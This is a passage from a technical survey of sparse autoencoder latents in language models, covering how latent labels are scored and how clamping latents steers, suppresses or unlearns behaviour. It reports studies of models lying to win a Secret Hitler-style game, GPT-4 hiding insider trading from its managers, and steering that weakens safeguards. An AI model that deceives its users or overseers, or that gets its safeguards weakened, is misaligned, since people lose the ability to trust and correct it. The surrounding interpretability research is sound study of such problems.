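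On most tasks, neurons chosen by label did about as well as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen by labels about numbers did better than random, but far worse than neurons chosen by activation. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the concept accounted for 80% of the effect. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer.

These labels were also inaccurate about inputs, so their failure doesn't show that an accurate input label would be useless. Choosing neurons by activation did succeed, which suggests that neurons that really track a concept matter, at least in large groups. The test has limited relevance to steering, though, because it measures whether later layers read a value from the neuron, whereas someone who amplifies a latent usually wants its concept to appear in the text the model writes.

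### Input scores and output scores

Arad and colleagues distinguish input latents, which mainly reflect what the model has read, from output latents, which mainly affect what it writes. They measure both roles using the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder direction promotes most. To find these tokens, they pass the direction through the model's final normalisation, LN, and multiply it by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which normally converts the last layer's vector into a number for every token in the vocabulary:

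ℓ(f) = LN(d_f) W_U

Researchers call this the logit lens. It is a shortcut, because it skips all the layers between the SAE and the output.

The input score measures whether the latent fires on the same tokens that it promotes. Arad and colleagues take 20 to 100 sentences per latent from Neuronpedia and pick the token in each with the highest activation. If T is the set of these tokens and ℓ is the set of 20 promoted tokens, then

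input score = |T ∩ ℓ| / |T|

For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the latent by ten times the highest activation that any latent reaches on the prompt. They then look at whichever of the 20 promoted tokens is now most probable. If p is its probability, r is its rank among all tokens and |V| is the size of the vocabulary, then

P = (1 − r / |V|) p

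output score = P (latent raised) − P (latent unchanged)

The vocabulary is so large that the factor in brackets is close to 1 for any token the model is likely to produce. On a neutral prompt, the second term is close to zero. The output score is therefore roughly the probability that the model, with the latent raised, assigns to whichever of the latent's own tokens ranks highest. Computing the score takes about six seconds per latent on one GPU, or a little over a day for an SAE with 16,000 latents.

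Latent 9508, at layer 8, fires on "primary" and promotes forms of the same word. Its input score is 0.822, but its output score is 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues had the model continue "She saw a", a weak intervention had no visible effect, and a stronger one produced a sentence about a teacher. At high strength the model repeated "school", as if the preceding word were "primary". A label such as "the word 'primary'" would describe the inputs well, but someone who clamped the latent to make the model output that word would mostly get words that tend to follow it.

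Latent 8827, at layer 22, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808. It promotes forms of "hair", and at a suitable strength the model wrote about a girl in a crowd with "her hair a mess". At too high a strength, it wrote only "hair". The tokens on which the latent fired most strongly included none of the tokens it promotes. An explainer model that saw only those passages might well write a label that doesn't mention hair, and a search for "hair" would then miss a good latent for making the model write about it.

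To see how common each role is, Arad and colleagues sampled 100 latents from every layer of Gemma 2 2B (2,600 in total) and Gemma 2 9B (4,200 in total). In the first half of each model, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. In between, both scores were usually low.

A latent that scores low on both measures may still affect the model's output. The scores depend on particular tokens, and subjects such as flattery or deception have no fixed vocabulary. A latent that made the model more deceptive in many different wordings could have a low output score because no single token became much more probable. A high output score is therefore stronger evidence that a latent can steer the model than a low one is that it can't.

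A few latents had both high input scores and high output scores, and amplifying them often produced a word that commonly appears with the promoted word. Amplifying a latent for "contact" made the model write "lenses", and one for "entered" made it write "into". Arad and colleagues checked this by measuring how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. Latents with an input score of at least 0.1 tended to produce words that commonly accompany their top token, whatever their output score. The researchers conclude that such latents may be worse for steering even when their output score is high.

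### Filtering latents by output score

Arad and colleagues then tested whether discarding latents with low output scores improves steering. For each latent, the model continued 50 short prompts by up to 20 tokens, and they measured generation success as the average number of promoted tokens per continuation. They chose the steering strength that best balanced generation success against how natural the text was, excluding strengths that produced more than three promoted tokens on average.

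Without a filter, average generation success was 0.5 to 0.6 in the two models. Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.9 raised it to between 1.1 and 1.4. A threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of latents and raised the average by around 0.4, while removing the same number at random made no significant difference. Part of the improvement comes from using later layers, where the unfiltered average was already about 0.8, but the filter still raised the average in those layers to between 1.1 and 1.4.

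This test is somewhat circular, because the output score and generation success count the same 20 tokens. If raising a latent makes one of those tokens very probable after "In my experience,", it will probably do so after other short phrases too. The result is useful because it shows that one measurement that takes little compute predicts an effect over many prompts, but it doesn't show that the effect matches anything a person asked for.

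A run on *AxBench*, which labels each latent with a concept in words, comes closer to that. Arad and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of latents and concepts from layers 20 and 31 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. For each pair, they tuned the steering strength on five instructions and evaluated the model's answers to five others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, for fluency and for relevance to the instruction. The overall score for a concept is the harmonic mean of its three average ratings, so it is zero if none of the five answers contains the concept.

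| SAE steering | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Published *AxBench* result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues claim a two- to threefold improvement by comparing their best filtered results with the published ones. But their own run already scored higher than the published results before any filtering. Filtering raised that run's score by 86% at layer 20 but by only 21% at layer 31, where about three quarters of the gain over the published result came from rerunning the experiment. They suggest that the rerun may have scored higher because it sampled different instructions or because ratings by a language model are unstable. Their formula for raising latents also differs from the benchmark's,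 which may have contributed.

The comparison with other methods has a similar problem. At layer 31, the filtered latents score higher than the 0.401 published for ReFT-r1, a method that learns a direction from examples of the concept, but their average leaves out every concept whose latent failed the filter. A higher average over the remaining concepts doesn't help someone who needs a latent for one particular concept. At layer 20, the paper puts the filtered latents at 90.7% of the best comparable method. That percentage matches a comparison with LoRA, which scored 0.602. Compared with ReFT-r1, which scored 0.630, it would be 87%.

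The output score also doesn't use the label. It tests a latent against the tokens of its own decoder direction, so a latent labeled "formal letters" that strongly promotes "hair" would easily score high. A high score suggests that amplifying the latent will produce its promoted tokens, but the user still has to read those tokens to see whether they relate to the label. The score provides little evidence about suppression, because Arad and colleagues compute it by amplifying the latent.

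### Labels written from effects

In their hand audit of 50 labels, Parkhamchuk and Payne found seven that described inputs although the latent was about outputs. Paulo and colleagues had found that input-based scores correlate negatively with a score based on interventions. If a label should predict the effect of clamping a latent, the explainer model could write the label from that effect. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) propose two ways to write labels from outputs in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*.

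VocabProj applies the logit lens to a latent's direction and gives the explainer model the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. This takes only one matrix multiplication. TokenChange measures the latent's effect by running the model on 32 random passages from the Pile with the latent clamped to a high value. It averages the change in each token's logit across all positions, ranks the tokens by that average, and gives the explainer model the 20 at each end. GPT-4o mini wrote the labels for both methods.

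One latent fires mainly in sentences about business and competition, but when someone amplifies it, the model writes about war. Neither fact describes the latent adequately by itself, but together they suggest that it promotes the idea of war in commercial and social settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war". Someone who amplified it because its label mentioned business would be surprised to get text about war.

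Gur-Arieh and colleagues test labels separately on inputs and outputs. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro uses the label to write five sentences that should make the latent fire and five that should not, and the label passes if the first group has a higher average activation. For the output test, they clamp the latent at four strengths while the model continues three open-ended prompts. A judge model then reads the label and three sets of continuations, two of which come from clamping other random latents, and has to pick the set produced by the labeled latent, which it would do a third of the time by guessing.

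For latents on the main activation vectors of Gemma 2 2B, labels written from the passages that most strongly activate each latent passed the output test 49.2% of the time. VocabProj labels passed 56.5% of the time and TokenChange labels 54.9%, each with a margin of error of about two points. If the judge guesses whenever a label is no help, about 24% of the labels written from passages and 35% of the VocabProj labels identified the latent's effect. Writing labels from effects therefore helps, but most latents still lack a label that predicts what clamping them does.

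The labels may not have caused all of these failures. If clamping an input latent barely changes what the model writes about, no label could help the judge recognise the text. VocabProj did worst in early layers, where Arad and colleagues found mostly input latents. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also describe their output test as fairly noisy.

In the input test, labels written from the most strongly activating passages generally did better. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 85.6% of them passed, compared with 71.2% of VocabProj labels. The gap was much smaller on Gemma 2 latents, where labels written from both kinds of output evidence came within 3.5 points of those written from passages. Labels that combined input and output evidence did best overall, improving on the best single method for Gemma 2 by 6–10% in both tests. The most successful combination in the output test was a list of the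 separate labels, which a public database could easily provide.

How often do the two kinds of label disagree? Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared them by hand for 100 Gemma Scope latents, using only labels that had passed both tests:

| Relation between the labels | Share |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that make sense together | 23% |
| The output label is a more general version of the input label | 23% |
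| No clear relation | 13% |

One latent in the second row has an input label about political events and milestones and an output label about days, weeks and months. In the last row, one latent has an input label about notable places and organisations and an output label about self-reflection and purpose. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had already removed labels that failed either test, so input and output labels probably disagree more often among latents in general.

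Output labels can also help find inputs that activate a latent. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested 1,850 latents that had never fired on Neuronpedia's texts. For each latent, they tried 1,600 prompts written from the output labels or assembled from the promoted and suppressed tokens. Of the latents on the main activation vectors, 62% fired on at least one prompt, compared with only 9% of those on the output of a layer's feed-forward block. Most successes came from a prompt with a single token after the marker that begins every text. With so many attempts per latent, one success is weak evidence that the label describes what normally makes the latent fire.

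Labels of this kind also have limits. They can only describe effects that show up in particular tokens, so they may fail for a latent that responds to position in a text. For simplicity, Gur-Arieh and colleagues also did not distinguish concepts that a latent promotes from those it suppresses. Anyone clamping a latent needs to know which it does, because confusing the two reverses the intended correction.

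### Influence on a particular answer

Some methods skip labels and measure which latents contribute to the answer that a model is giving. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, define the influence of a latent at a token as the drop in the model's support for its answer when the latent goes to zero there. Removing every latent in turn would be slow, so their method, GradSAE, estimates the drop from a gradient:

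influence of f at token n ≈ (∂p / ∂z_f,n) × z_f,n

Here p is the model's support for the answer and z_f,n is the latent's activation at the token. The gradient measures how sensitive the answer is to a small change in the activation, and multiplying it by the activation estimates the effect of removing the activation entirely. A latent that fires strongly can still have little or no influence if the gradient is near zero. Shu and colleagues average the estimates over the prompt and keep latents with a positive influence.

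They tried this on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, with a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 9 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. They used only questions that the model normally answers correctly. Removing the ten latents with the highest average activation left 92% of the answers exactly right, while removing the ten with the highest influence left 51%. The difference was larger in later layers. At layer 31, they removed about half as many latents as fire on a token, which left 70% of the answers right when they chose the latents by activation and 7% when they chose them by influence.

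As expected, the model loses its answer when researchers remove the latents chosen for supporting that answer. A more informative result is that only 18% of the roughly 50 most active latents were also among the 50 most influential. For different questions about the same passage, 90% of the most active latents were the same, but only half of the most influential ones were. Activation mostly reflects the passage, which the questions share, while influence also depends on what the model is about to answer.

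Latents that strongly influence a model's output can still be unreliable for steering it. Shu and colleagues replaced the influential latents for one question with those for another question about the same passage, to see whether the model would give the other answer. The best result was an F1 of 10% for overlap with the words of that answer, compared with 7% when they chose latents by activation. Replacing more latents made the results worse because the output became incoherent.

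### One latent with different effects

GradSAE finds different influential latents for different questions, which raises the possibility that a single latent also has different effects in different contexts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, examined this with a method called Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. They remove one latent from the SAE's reconstruction in many contexts where it fires, and record how the model's logits change each time. Logits are the numbers, one per token in the vocabulary, from which the model computes its probabilities. If Δ_i is the list of changes in context i, the agreement between n contexts is the average similarity over all pairs:

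C = (1 / (n(n − 1))) Σ_{i≠k} cos(Δ_i, Δ_k)

C is 1 if removing the latent always shifts the logits in the same direction, regardless of the size of the shift, and can fall below zero if the shifts oppose one another. When there is no single direction, the method checks for other simple patterns, such as two opposite directions or a few directions that together account for most of the changes.

The experiments used three SAE designs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, each with about 65,000 latents. Hoang and colleagues chose latents in two ways. Some were involved in recalling which country a city is in, so they concern stored facts. Others fired on at least 90% of the examples in tasks that depend on the prompt, such as copying a word that appeared earlier, applying a made-up rule or following a translation format. Adding up the results for the three designs gives these totals:

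| Effect of removing the latent | Stored facts | Tasks that depend on the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| One shared direction | 25 (0.2%) | 3 (1%) |
| Some other simple pattern | 2,058 (19%) | 3 (1%) |
| Diffuse | 2,589 (24%) | 74 (31%) |
| No pattern assigned | 5,960 (56%) | 159 (67%) |

The totals leave out fact latents with fewer than eight usable contexts, and latents that recur across the prompt tasks are counted more than once. Hoang and colleagues caution against drawing conclusions from the cases in the last row, which fitted none of their categories. Even so, only a tiny fraction of the latents passed the test for a consistent effect.

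A clamp always adds a vector along d_f at the SAE's layer, but later layers combine the altered vector with everything else in the context, so the same change can affect the output differently in different prompts. Suppose a latent helps the model copy an earlier word. Removing it lowers the logit of "apple" in one prompt and of "car" in another. Removing a latent about France might favour other countries in one sentence and other languages in the next.

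Latents with inconsistent effects can still be important. In one of the prompt tasks, the model had to give the label that the prompt assigned to certain trigger words. Removing nine latents together cut accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing nine others that fire about as often and as strongly left it at 94% on average. A label such as "applies a rule from the prompt" could be correct for such latents, but no one could use it to predict which words a clamp will make more or less likely.

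The finding is limited by more than the single model and layer. Hoang and colleagues used at most 64 contexts per latent and chose latents through a few structured tasks. If removing a latent made "France" less likely in one sentence and "French" less likely in another, their measure would count these as different effects, though a person might regard them as the same. They also removed latents but never amplified them. Clamping a latent to a very high value may have more uniform effects, since it can overwhelm the context, as when the model wrote nothing but "hair". The evidence is therefore stronger for corrections that suppress a latent than for those that amplify one.

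All of these methods learn about a latent's effect by intervening on it or by inspecting its tokens or gradients. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) instead tries to predict, before any steering, how stable a latent's effect will be across contexts and how far it will spread to other latents. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) makes predictions from the decoder directions alone. In its example, a latent in a dense cluster needs a much weaker intervention to make the model refuse a request than one whose direction has few close neighbours. The proposed reason is that steering is never perfectly targeted, so clamping a latent in a crowded region also pushes the model along similar directions, which the latent's label doesn't mention.

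## What each kind of label error does to a clamp

The effect of a label error depends on whether someone sets the latent to zero or turns it up. Setting it to zero changes only the texts on which it fires, so the label's precision and recall determine how much of the target the intervention reaches and how much else it alters. Turning it up changes every text, whatever the label's precision and recall.

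### Setting a latent to zero

In the clamp equation, x_int = x + (α − z_f(x)) d_f, setting α to zero gives

x_int = x − z_f(x) d_f

Where the latent doesn't fire, z_f(x) is zero and the clamp leaves the activation vector unchanged. The clamp can therefore change the model's output only on texts in A, the set of texts where the latent fires on at least one token. This assumes that the clamp adds the SAE's reconstruction error back. Otherwise, the output changes slightly on every text.

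Suppose that the person who chose the latent trusted its label, and wants to change every text that fits the label, the set L, and no others. Then

share of intended texts that the clamp reaches = |L ∩ A| / |L| = label precision

share of altered texts that the person meant to alter = |L ∩ A| / |A| = label recall

This is why a correction does too little when the label is too broad and too much when the label is too narrow. A label that is too broad leads people to expect effects that the latent can't produce.

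In the invented corpus of 100,000 texts, zeroing the three latents for flattery, flattery of poems and gardening has these results:

| Label error | Intended texts | Reached | Missed | Other texts altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too broad | 1,000 | 50 | 950 | 0 |
| Too narrow | 50 | 50 | 0 | 950 |
| Wrong | 1,000 | 10 | 990 | 990 |

With the broad label, the model stops flattering poets but still flatters everybody else. Somebody who tested the clamp only on a poem would think it worked. With the narrow label, the correction works on every intended text, so a person would have to check other texts to notice a problem. The other 950 texts here also contain flattery, so a person who wanted less flattery of any kind might welcome the change, although they couldn't have predicted it from the label. With the wrong label, both failures occur, because nearly all the flattery remains and the model's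 answers about gardening change.

SAE labels tend to be too broad, and automatic scoring often fails to detect this. So when a latent is zeroed, the most likely undetected failure is that the correction leaves much of the targeted behavior unchanged, rather than that it damages unrelated answers.

Published figures on side effects often use a different denominator. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025) studies how to remove a subject from a model's knowledge. It defines coverage as the probability that a clamp acts on a text about the subject, which corresponds to label precision. Its side-effect rate is the probability that the clamp acts on an unrelated text, or |A \ L| divided by the number of texts outside L. If the target is rare, this rate can be low even when most of the texts the clamp alters fall outside L. For the narrow label, the rate is 950 out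 of 99,950, or just under 1%, although 95% of the altered texts fall outside L.

The side effects also depend on where people use the model. Zeroing the gardening latent would do far more damage in a garden centre's chatbot than in a programming assistant.

### Texts that the clamp reaches but doesn't correct

Label precision sets only an upper limit on a clamp's success, because a clamp can change a text's activation vectors without changing the output. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, give an example from an early two-billion-parameter Gemma model. One latent fires on text about evolution, natural selection and adaptation. It also fires on a multiple-choice question about antibiotic resistance in bats, mainly on the correct answer, A. When they set the latent to zero, the model still chose A with a probability above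 0.99.

Changing the answer required pushing the latent well below zero. Values down to −5 made very little difference. Between −10 and −15, the probability of A began to fall, and at about −20, the model chose C with a probability above 0.99. Even then, the clamp changed the answer for only 19 of the 24 possible orderings of the four options, and the model still answered correctly for the others.

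Timing can also limit a correction, because a latent's activation at one token influences only later tokens. If a latent fires on the flattering word, the model has already written that word by the time the clamp acts. Zeroing the latent may affect the rest of the sentence, but it can't prevent the compliment.

The model may also carry part of the concept in other latents, as with the latent for "short" that had absorbed "begins with S", or in the reconstruction error, which the clamp leaves unchanged. Later layers may also compensate for the clamp, which *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) calls self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) warns that self-repair can let a behaviour partly survive the removal of a component that normally produces it. The known cases mostly involve attention heads, neurons and whole layers, so it is unclear how much self-repair protects a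 concept when somebody zeroes an SAE latent. Self-repair doesn't always succeed. When Hoang and colleagues removed nine latents at once, the model failed most of a task it had previously done perfectly.

### Clamping below zero

Farrell and colleagues apply the negative value only where the latent fires and leave it at zero elsewhere. If the value is −c, the change is

x_int = x − (c + z_f(x)) d_f where z_f(x) > 0, and x_int = x elsewhere

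The clamp still alters only the texts in A, so label precision and recall keep their meaning. But it changes texts with weak activations much more than zeroing does. The latent for evolution reached 10.88 on biology texts and at most 2.6 on ordinary web text, where it fired on passages about adaptation, survival and advantages. Zeroing it subtracts up to 10.88 d_f from the first group and up to 2.6 d_f from the second, about a quarter as much. Clamping it at −20 subtracts up to 30.88 d_f from the first and up to 22.6 d_f from the second, nearly three quarters as much.

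This makes narrow labels more harmful, since they often leave out texts on which the latent fires weakly. Zeroing the latent barely changes the model's output on those texts, but a clamp strong enough to correct the output on the intended texts may also change it substantially on the others. In this example the harm was small. Farrell and colleagues found that the clamp values that changed the answer caused very little loss of accuracy in predicting web text, and that clamping as low as −30 caused no drop in accuracy on unrelated exam questions.

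An intervention alters every text, including those on which the latent is inactive, if it sets the latent to a fixed negative value on every token or, as *Qwen-Scope* does, subtracts a fixed multiple of the decoder direction everywhere. The label's precision and recall then no longer determine which texts change.

A strong negative clamp may also work for reasons that have little to do with the latent's concept. Farrell and colleagues tested this by clamping a randomly chosen latent whenever the intended one fired. On Gemma 2 2B, this removed much less of the targeted knowledge and damaged general text prediction more than clamping the intended latent did. On the older model, the random directions worked just as well, so an accurate description of when the latents fire would have been enough to predict the result.

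The method in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues, 2025) sets one latent to −500 whenever any of ten other latents, all for hazardous biology, rises above a small threshold. The researchers chose the clamped latent because its label on Neuronpedia concerns refusal. Accuracy on hazardous biology questions fell from 59% to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while accuracy on general subjects fell from 57% to 54%. If the label described the latent's effect, a large negative value should make the model less likely to refuse, which wouldn't explain the drop in biology accuracy. The model produced gibberish in a small test of its resistance to attack, so the clamp may simply have disrupted the model.

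### Clamping several latents from one search

A search for "flattery" returns many latents, and someone may clamp all the promising ones. If they set k latents to zero, the changes add up:

x_int = x − Σ z_i(x) d_i

The clamp now alters every text on which at least one of the latents fires, the union of A_1 to A_k. Adding a latent can raise but never lower the share of intended texts that the clamp reaches. The share of altered texts that the person meant to alter can rise or fall, depending on whether the new latent is more or less accurate than the ones already chosen.

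To continue the example, suppose that a search for "flattery" returns the latent for flattery of poems, which fires on 50 texts, and another that fires on exactly the 300 texts that flatter cooking. Clamping both reaches 35% of the flattery and alters no other texts. If the search also returns the wrongly labelled latent for gardening, its 1,000 texts include ten with some other kind of flattery. Clamping it too raises the reach to 36%, but the share of altered texts that contain flattery falls from 100% to 27% (360 out of 1,350). One wrong label can therefore undo the accuracy of several good ones, and the risk grows further down the search results.

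But a single latent often can't cover a whole concept. If an SAE has split the concept among several latents, or specific latents have absorbed parts of a general one, only a group can cover it. In experiments that chose latents by where they fire instead of by label, groups of moderate size did best. Muhamed and colleagues found that 10 latents sometimes removed too little knowledge of the target subject, 20 worked well, and 30 began to affect unrelated subjects at high strengths. Farrell and colleagues found that 10 latents harmed general text prediction less than 20 or 50 did.

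Muhamed and colleagues reduce side effects by clamping only when the latents fire often enough. For a text x of T tokens, they compute the share of tokens on which any latent in the chosen group S fires:

ρ(x) = (1/T) Σ_t 1[z_j > 0 at token t for some j in S]

They clamp the group only if ρ(x) exceeds a threshold. This avoids clamping on unrelated texts where a latent fires once or twice, and it misses no intended text if all of them are above the threshold. With strong clamps, the method kept accuracy on unrelated exam questions above 99% of its original level, whereas clamping the same latents wherever they fired reduced that accuracy.

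They also tried the method on 20 latents they found by searching Neuronpedia for biology and 20 they found by searching for cybersecurity. Of nine thresholds, the best was 60% of tokens for biology and 20% for cybersecurity. Such thresholds suit texts that are about one subject throughout. But flattery may take up a single sentence of a long answer, and a 20% threshold would then exempt most of the texts the person wanted to correct.

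### Amplifying a latent

To amplify a latent, somebody sets α to a high value at every token. Where the latent is silent, the change to the activation vector is the full α d_f. Where it already fires, the change is smaller. Amplification thus has its largest effect on texts that the label, if accurate, doesn't describe. (If the latent's activation is already above α, the clamp lowers it.)

The clamp now alters every text in the corpus. It therefore reaches all the intended texts, and the share of altered texts that were intended equals the share of the corpus that fits the label, which is 1% for flattery. Both figures would be the same for any latent, so label precision and recall no longer help distinguish a good choice from a bad one. The choice now depends on the effect of adding d_f to texts of every kind.

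If a latent's effect matched its triggers, each label error would still have a recognisable result. Amplifying the latent with the broad label would make the model flatter people's poems, or perhaps bring up poems unprompted, but not flatter people in general. Amplifying the one with the narrow label would make the model flatter everything, and amplifying the one with the wrong label would make it talk about gardening. In practice, effects and triggers often differ. For example, amplifying the latent for "primary" led the model to write about schools.

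Clamping a latent can also affect more than the labelled subject, even when the label is accurate. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that steering with latents whose labels describe harmless subjects can weaken a model's safeguards.

### Predicting side effects before steering

Labels are a poor guide to what amplification will disturb, so another warning would help. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Evan Duan tests whether properties of a latent that take little computation to measure can provide one. The experiments use 300 latents from each of four models and 48-token passages from Wikipedia. For each latent, Duan adds its decoder direction once, at the last token of a passage. Duan then measures how consistently the logits move in the same direction across passages, including those where the latent is inactive,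 and how many frequently active latents in a later layer's SAE change noticeably.

The predictions use no labels and no steering. They rely on four kinds of information:

- the geometry of the latent's encoder and decoder directions, including how close its decoder direction is to those of other latents;
- how often and how strongly the latent fires;
- which other latents fire with it;
- how widely its decoder direction would affect the vocabulary if it went straight to the output.

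A regression model learns from some of the latents and ranks the others. The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured ranks, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The model's inputs exclude how strongly the latent fires, to check that the other properties are informative without it.

| Model | Consistency of effect | Later latents disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.55 | 0.56 |
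| Pythia 70M | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.63 |

These correlations are moderate, but clearly higher than those from firing frequency alone. Duan then used the predictions to pick 25 to 32 latents that should steer cleanly and an equal number that should not, and compared the two groups on new passages. The first group's effects were both more consistent and less disruptive relative to their size only in GPT-2 Small. In Pythia, they were more consistent but not less disruptive. In Llama, they were no more consistent but disturbed about 26% fewer later latents for the same size of effect, while in Gemma the reduction was only 4%.

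Even the supposedly clean latents had inconsistent effects in two of the models. On this comparison's consistency scale, which runs from 0 to 1, they averaged 0.22 in Llama and 0.17 in Gemma, compared with 0.88 in Pythia. Clamping a clean latent in Llama would still change the logits differently from one passage to the next.

The single property that best predicted disturbance also differed between models. It was crowding among decoder directions in GPT-2 Small, the direct effect on the vocabulary in Pythia and Llama, and the length of the encoder direction in Gemma. Anyone screening latents in a new SAE would probably have to steer a few hundred of them first to learn which properties matter there.

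The main experiments use a single, fairly gentle strength. When Duan doubled it in GPT-2 Small, the clean group kept its advantage in consistency, but its advantage in side effects was no longer statistically significant. Many practical clamps are much stronger and act on every token. The method also can't detect a misdirected intervention, because a latent with the wrong label may steer cleanly towards the wrong concept.

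## Experiments that chose latents by their labels

Several experiments have tested the whole procedure, from searching the labels for a latent to clamping it and checking how the output changes. Choosing latents by label often worked when the target was a word or topic, such as bananas or coffee, but mostly failed when the target behavior was lying. Few of the experiments had the controls needed to find out why.

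### Lying to win a game

Testing whether clamps stop a model from lying requires a model that lies reliably and unambiguously. DeLeeuw and colleagues adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which one team tries to get its hidden leader elected and the other tries to prevent it. The model reads an invented record of the game up to the sixth round. It plays the hidden leader, whose team wins immediately if the others elect it, and two players have just demanded to know which team it is on. The game has a rule against lying, but nobody enforces it, and the prompt tells the model to play "ruthlessly to win".

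All 38 models in the study lied at least once, although some had as few as two trials, and Grok 3 lied in only two of ten. DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge that the lies are poor evidence of how models behave unprompted, because the models were instructed to win, but the models still lied reliably enough to test a clamp.

DeLeeuw and colleagues first checked which Gemma Scope latents fire during lies, searching the labels for words such as "deception", "dishonesty" and "manipulation". Most of these latents, including "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation", did not fire on most of the lies. Only one fired reliably, and its label was about secrecy in interactions. The deception latents also failed to fire on selected lies from an earlier experiment, in which GPT-4 played a stock trader and hid its use of inside information from its managers.

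The labels may still be accurate even though the latents did not fire. A lie in the game is often a sentence such as "I am a Liberal", which reads the same whether it is true or false. A latent that fires on stories of betrayal could be labeled correctly and still not fire when the model itself deceives someone.

For the clamping experiments, DeLeeuw and colleagues switched to Llama 3.3 70B and a nonpolitical version of the game about snails and slugs. They hand-picked more than 100 latents based on their labels and adjusted them on a scale from −1 (complete suppression) to +1 (the maximum). In the abstract, they call all of these latents "deception-related", but some were about identity or reporting.

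Turning down latents with deception labels never stopped the model from claiming to be a snail when it was the leader of the slugs. It lied with the latent labeled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" set to either end of the scale. Some adjustments changed the wording of the lie, and adjusting the identity latents often reduced the output to fragments such as "I am" and "Who is". By contrast, adjusting "Bananas and banana-related concepts" and similar latents could keep the model from mentioning bananas.

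The appendix lists three exceptions:

- Suppressing three latents at once occasionally prevented the lie but badly damaged the model's coherence.
- Turning up "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" made the model confess, in the style of a public apology.
- Turning up "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts that it otherwise answered truthfully.

The third is roughly what someone choosing by label might expect, though its label describes the victims of deception. The second is harder to find by label, because nobody trying to make a model honest would search for articles and linking words.

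### Two explanations that the game can't separate

DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that either the labels are inaccurate or strategic deception comes from computations spread over many latents. Under either explanation, clamping one latent labelled "deception" would not stop the model from lying.

Choosing latents by whether they were active just before the untruthful answer, rather than by their labels, could help distinguish the two explanations. Templeton and colleagues once corrected an untruthful answer this way. If clamping one latent chosen by this method stopped the lie about snails, faulty labels would be the more likely explanation. If only clamping a large group of latents stopped it, the second explanation would gain support.

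Many of the clamps may also have done nothing, because the latents were already inactive. The Gemma results make this plausible, but they come from a different model and SAE. DeLeeuw and colleagues don't report whether the latents they clamped in Llama were active during its lies. They do suggest that the latents behind the lie may also be needed to play the game, in which case some of the broken outputs might have come from clamping the right latents.

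The banana result shows that the dashboard can suppress a topic, but it does not show whether the dashboard could suppress a behaviour, even with perfect labels. A clamp can remove bananas from the output by making a few words unlikely, but this would not work for lying, because a model can lie in almost any words. A better control would apply the same settings to randomly chosen latents, to measure how often any strong adjustment produces a confession or a broken answer.

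DeLeeuw and colleagues had no budget for computing and call their findings preliminary. They list small samples and missing control conditions among the limitations, and they don't say how many times they tried each setting. The experiment is good evidence that a search for "deception" can return many latents that don't control a particular lie, but it can't show how often labels about deception are wrong.

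DeLeeuw and colleagues found clearer patterns when they ignored the labels. In a second experiment, they gave a Llama model 149 prompts that invited it to trade on inside information, and compared each latent's average activation when the model made the trade and when it refused. Plots of the activations separated the two groups. The latents that differed most had labels such as "Securities market regulation" and "Trade execution code patterns", and none of the four labels that the paper lists mentions deception. But this experiment tested willingness to trade, which isn't the same as lying, and it did not clamp any latents.

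### Coffee, coffins and tennis

When steering targets a topic, anyone can check the result by reading the output. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, 2026) repeated the main steering experiments of Templeton and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B. They used public SAEs for all 32 layers, with about 32,000 latents each and labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini. For each latent, they checked where it fired in short texts and then steered the model with it. A positive coefficient amplifies the latent, a negative one suppresses it, and zero leaves the model unchanged.

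| Label of the latent | Coefficient | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of coffee and related terms | 2 | The model's favourite drink changes from a margarita to coffee |
| Mentions of coffee and related terms | −2 | Coffee disappears from a sentence about Swedish breakfasts |
| Expressions of regret, mourning, and sadness | 10 | A cheerful sentence about summer turns sorrowful |
| References to lists and list-making processes | 15 | A description of photosynthesis becomes a labelled list |
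| References to coffee | −20 | "Coffin" disappears from a sentence about a funeral |
| References to exposure to hazards or influential experiences | −10 | "Exposure" disappears from a sentence about photography |
| Mentions of tennis and related terms | 1 | The model's favourite sport changes from baseball to soccer |
| References to pigeons and airborne topics | 2, 5 and 10 | The model's example of a bird changes from a hummingbird to an American robin |

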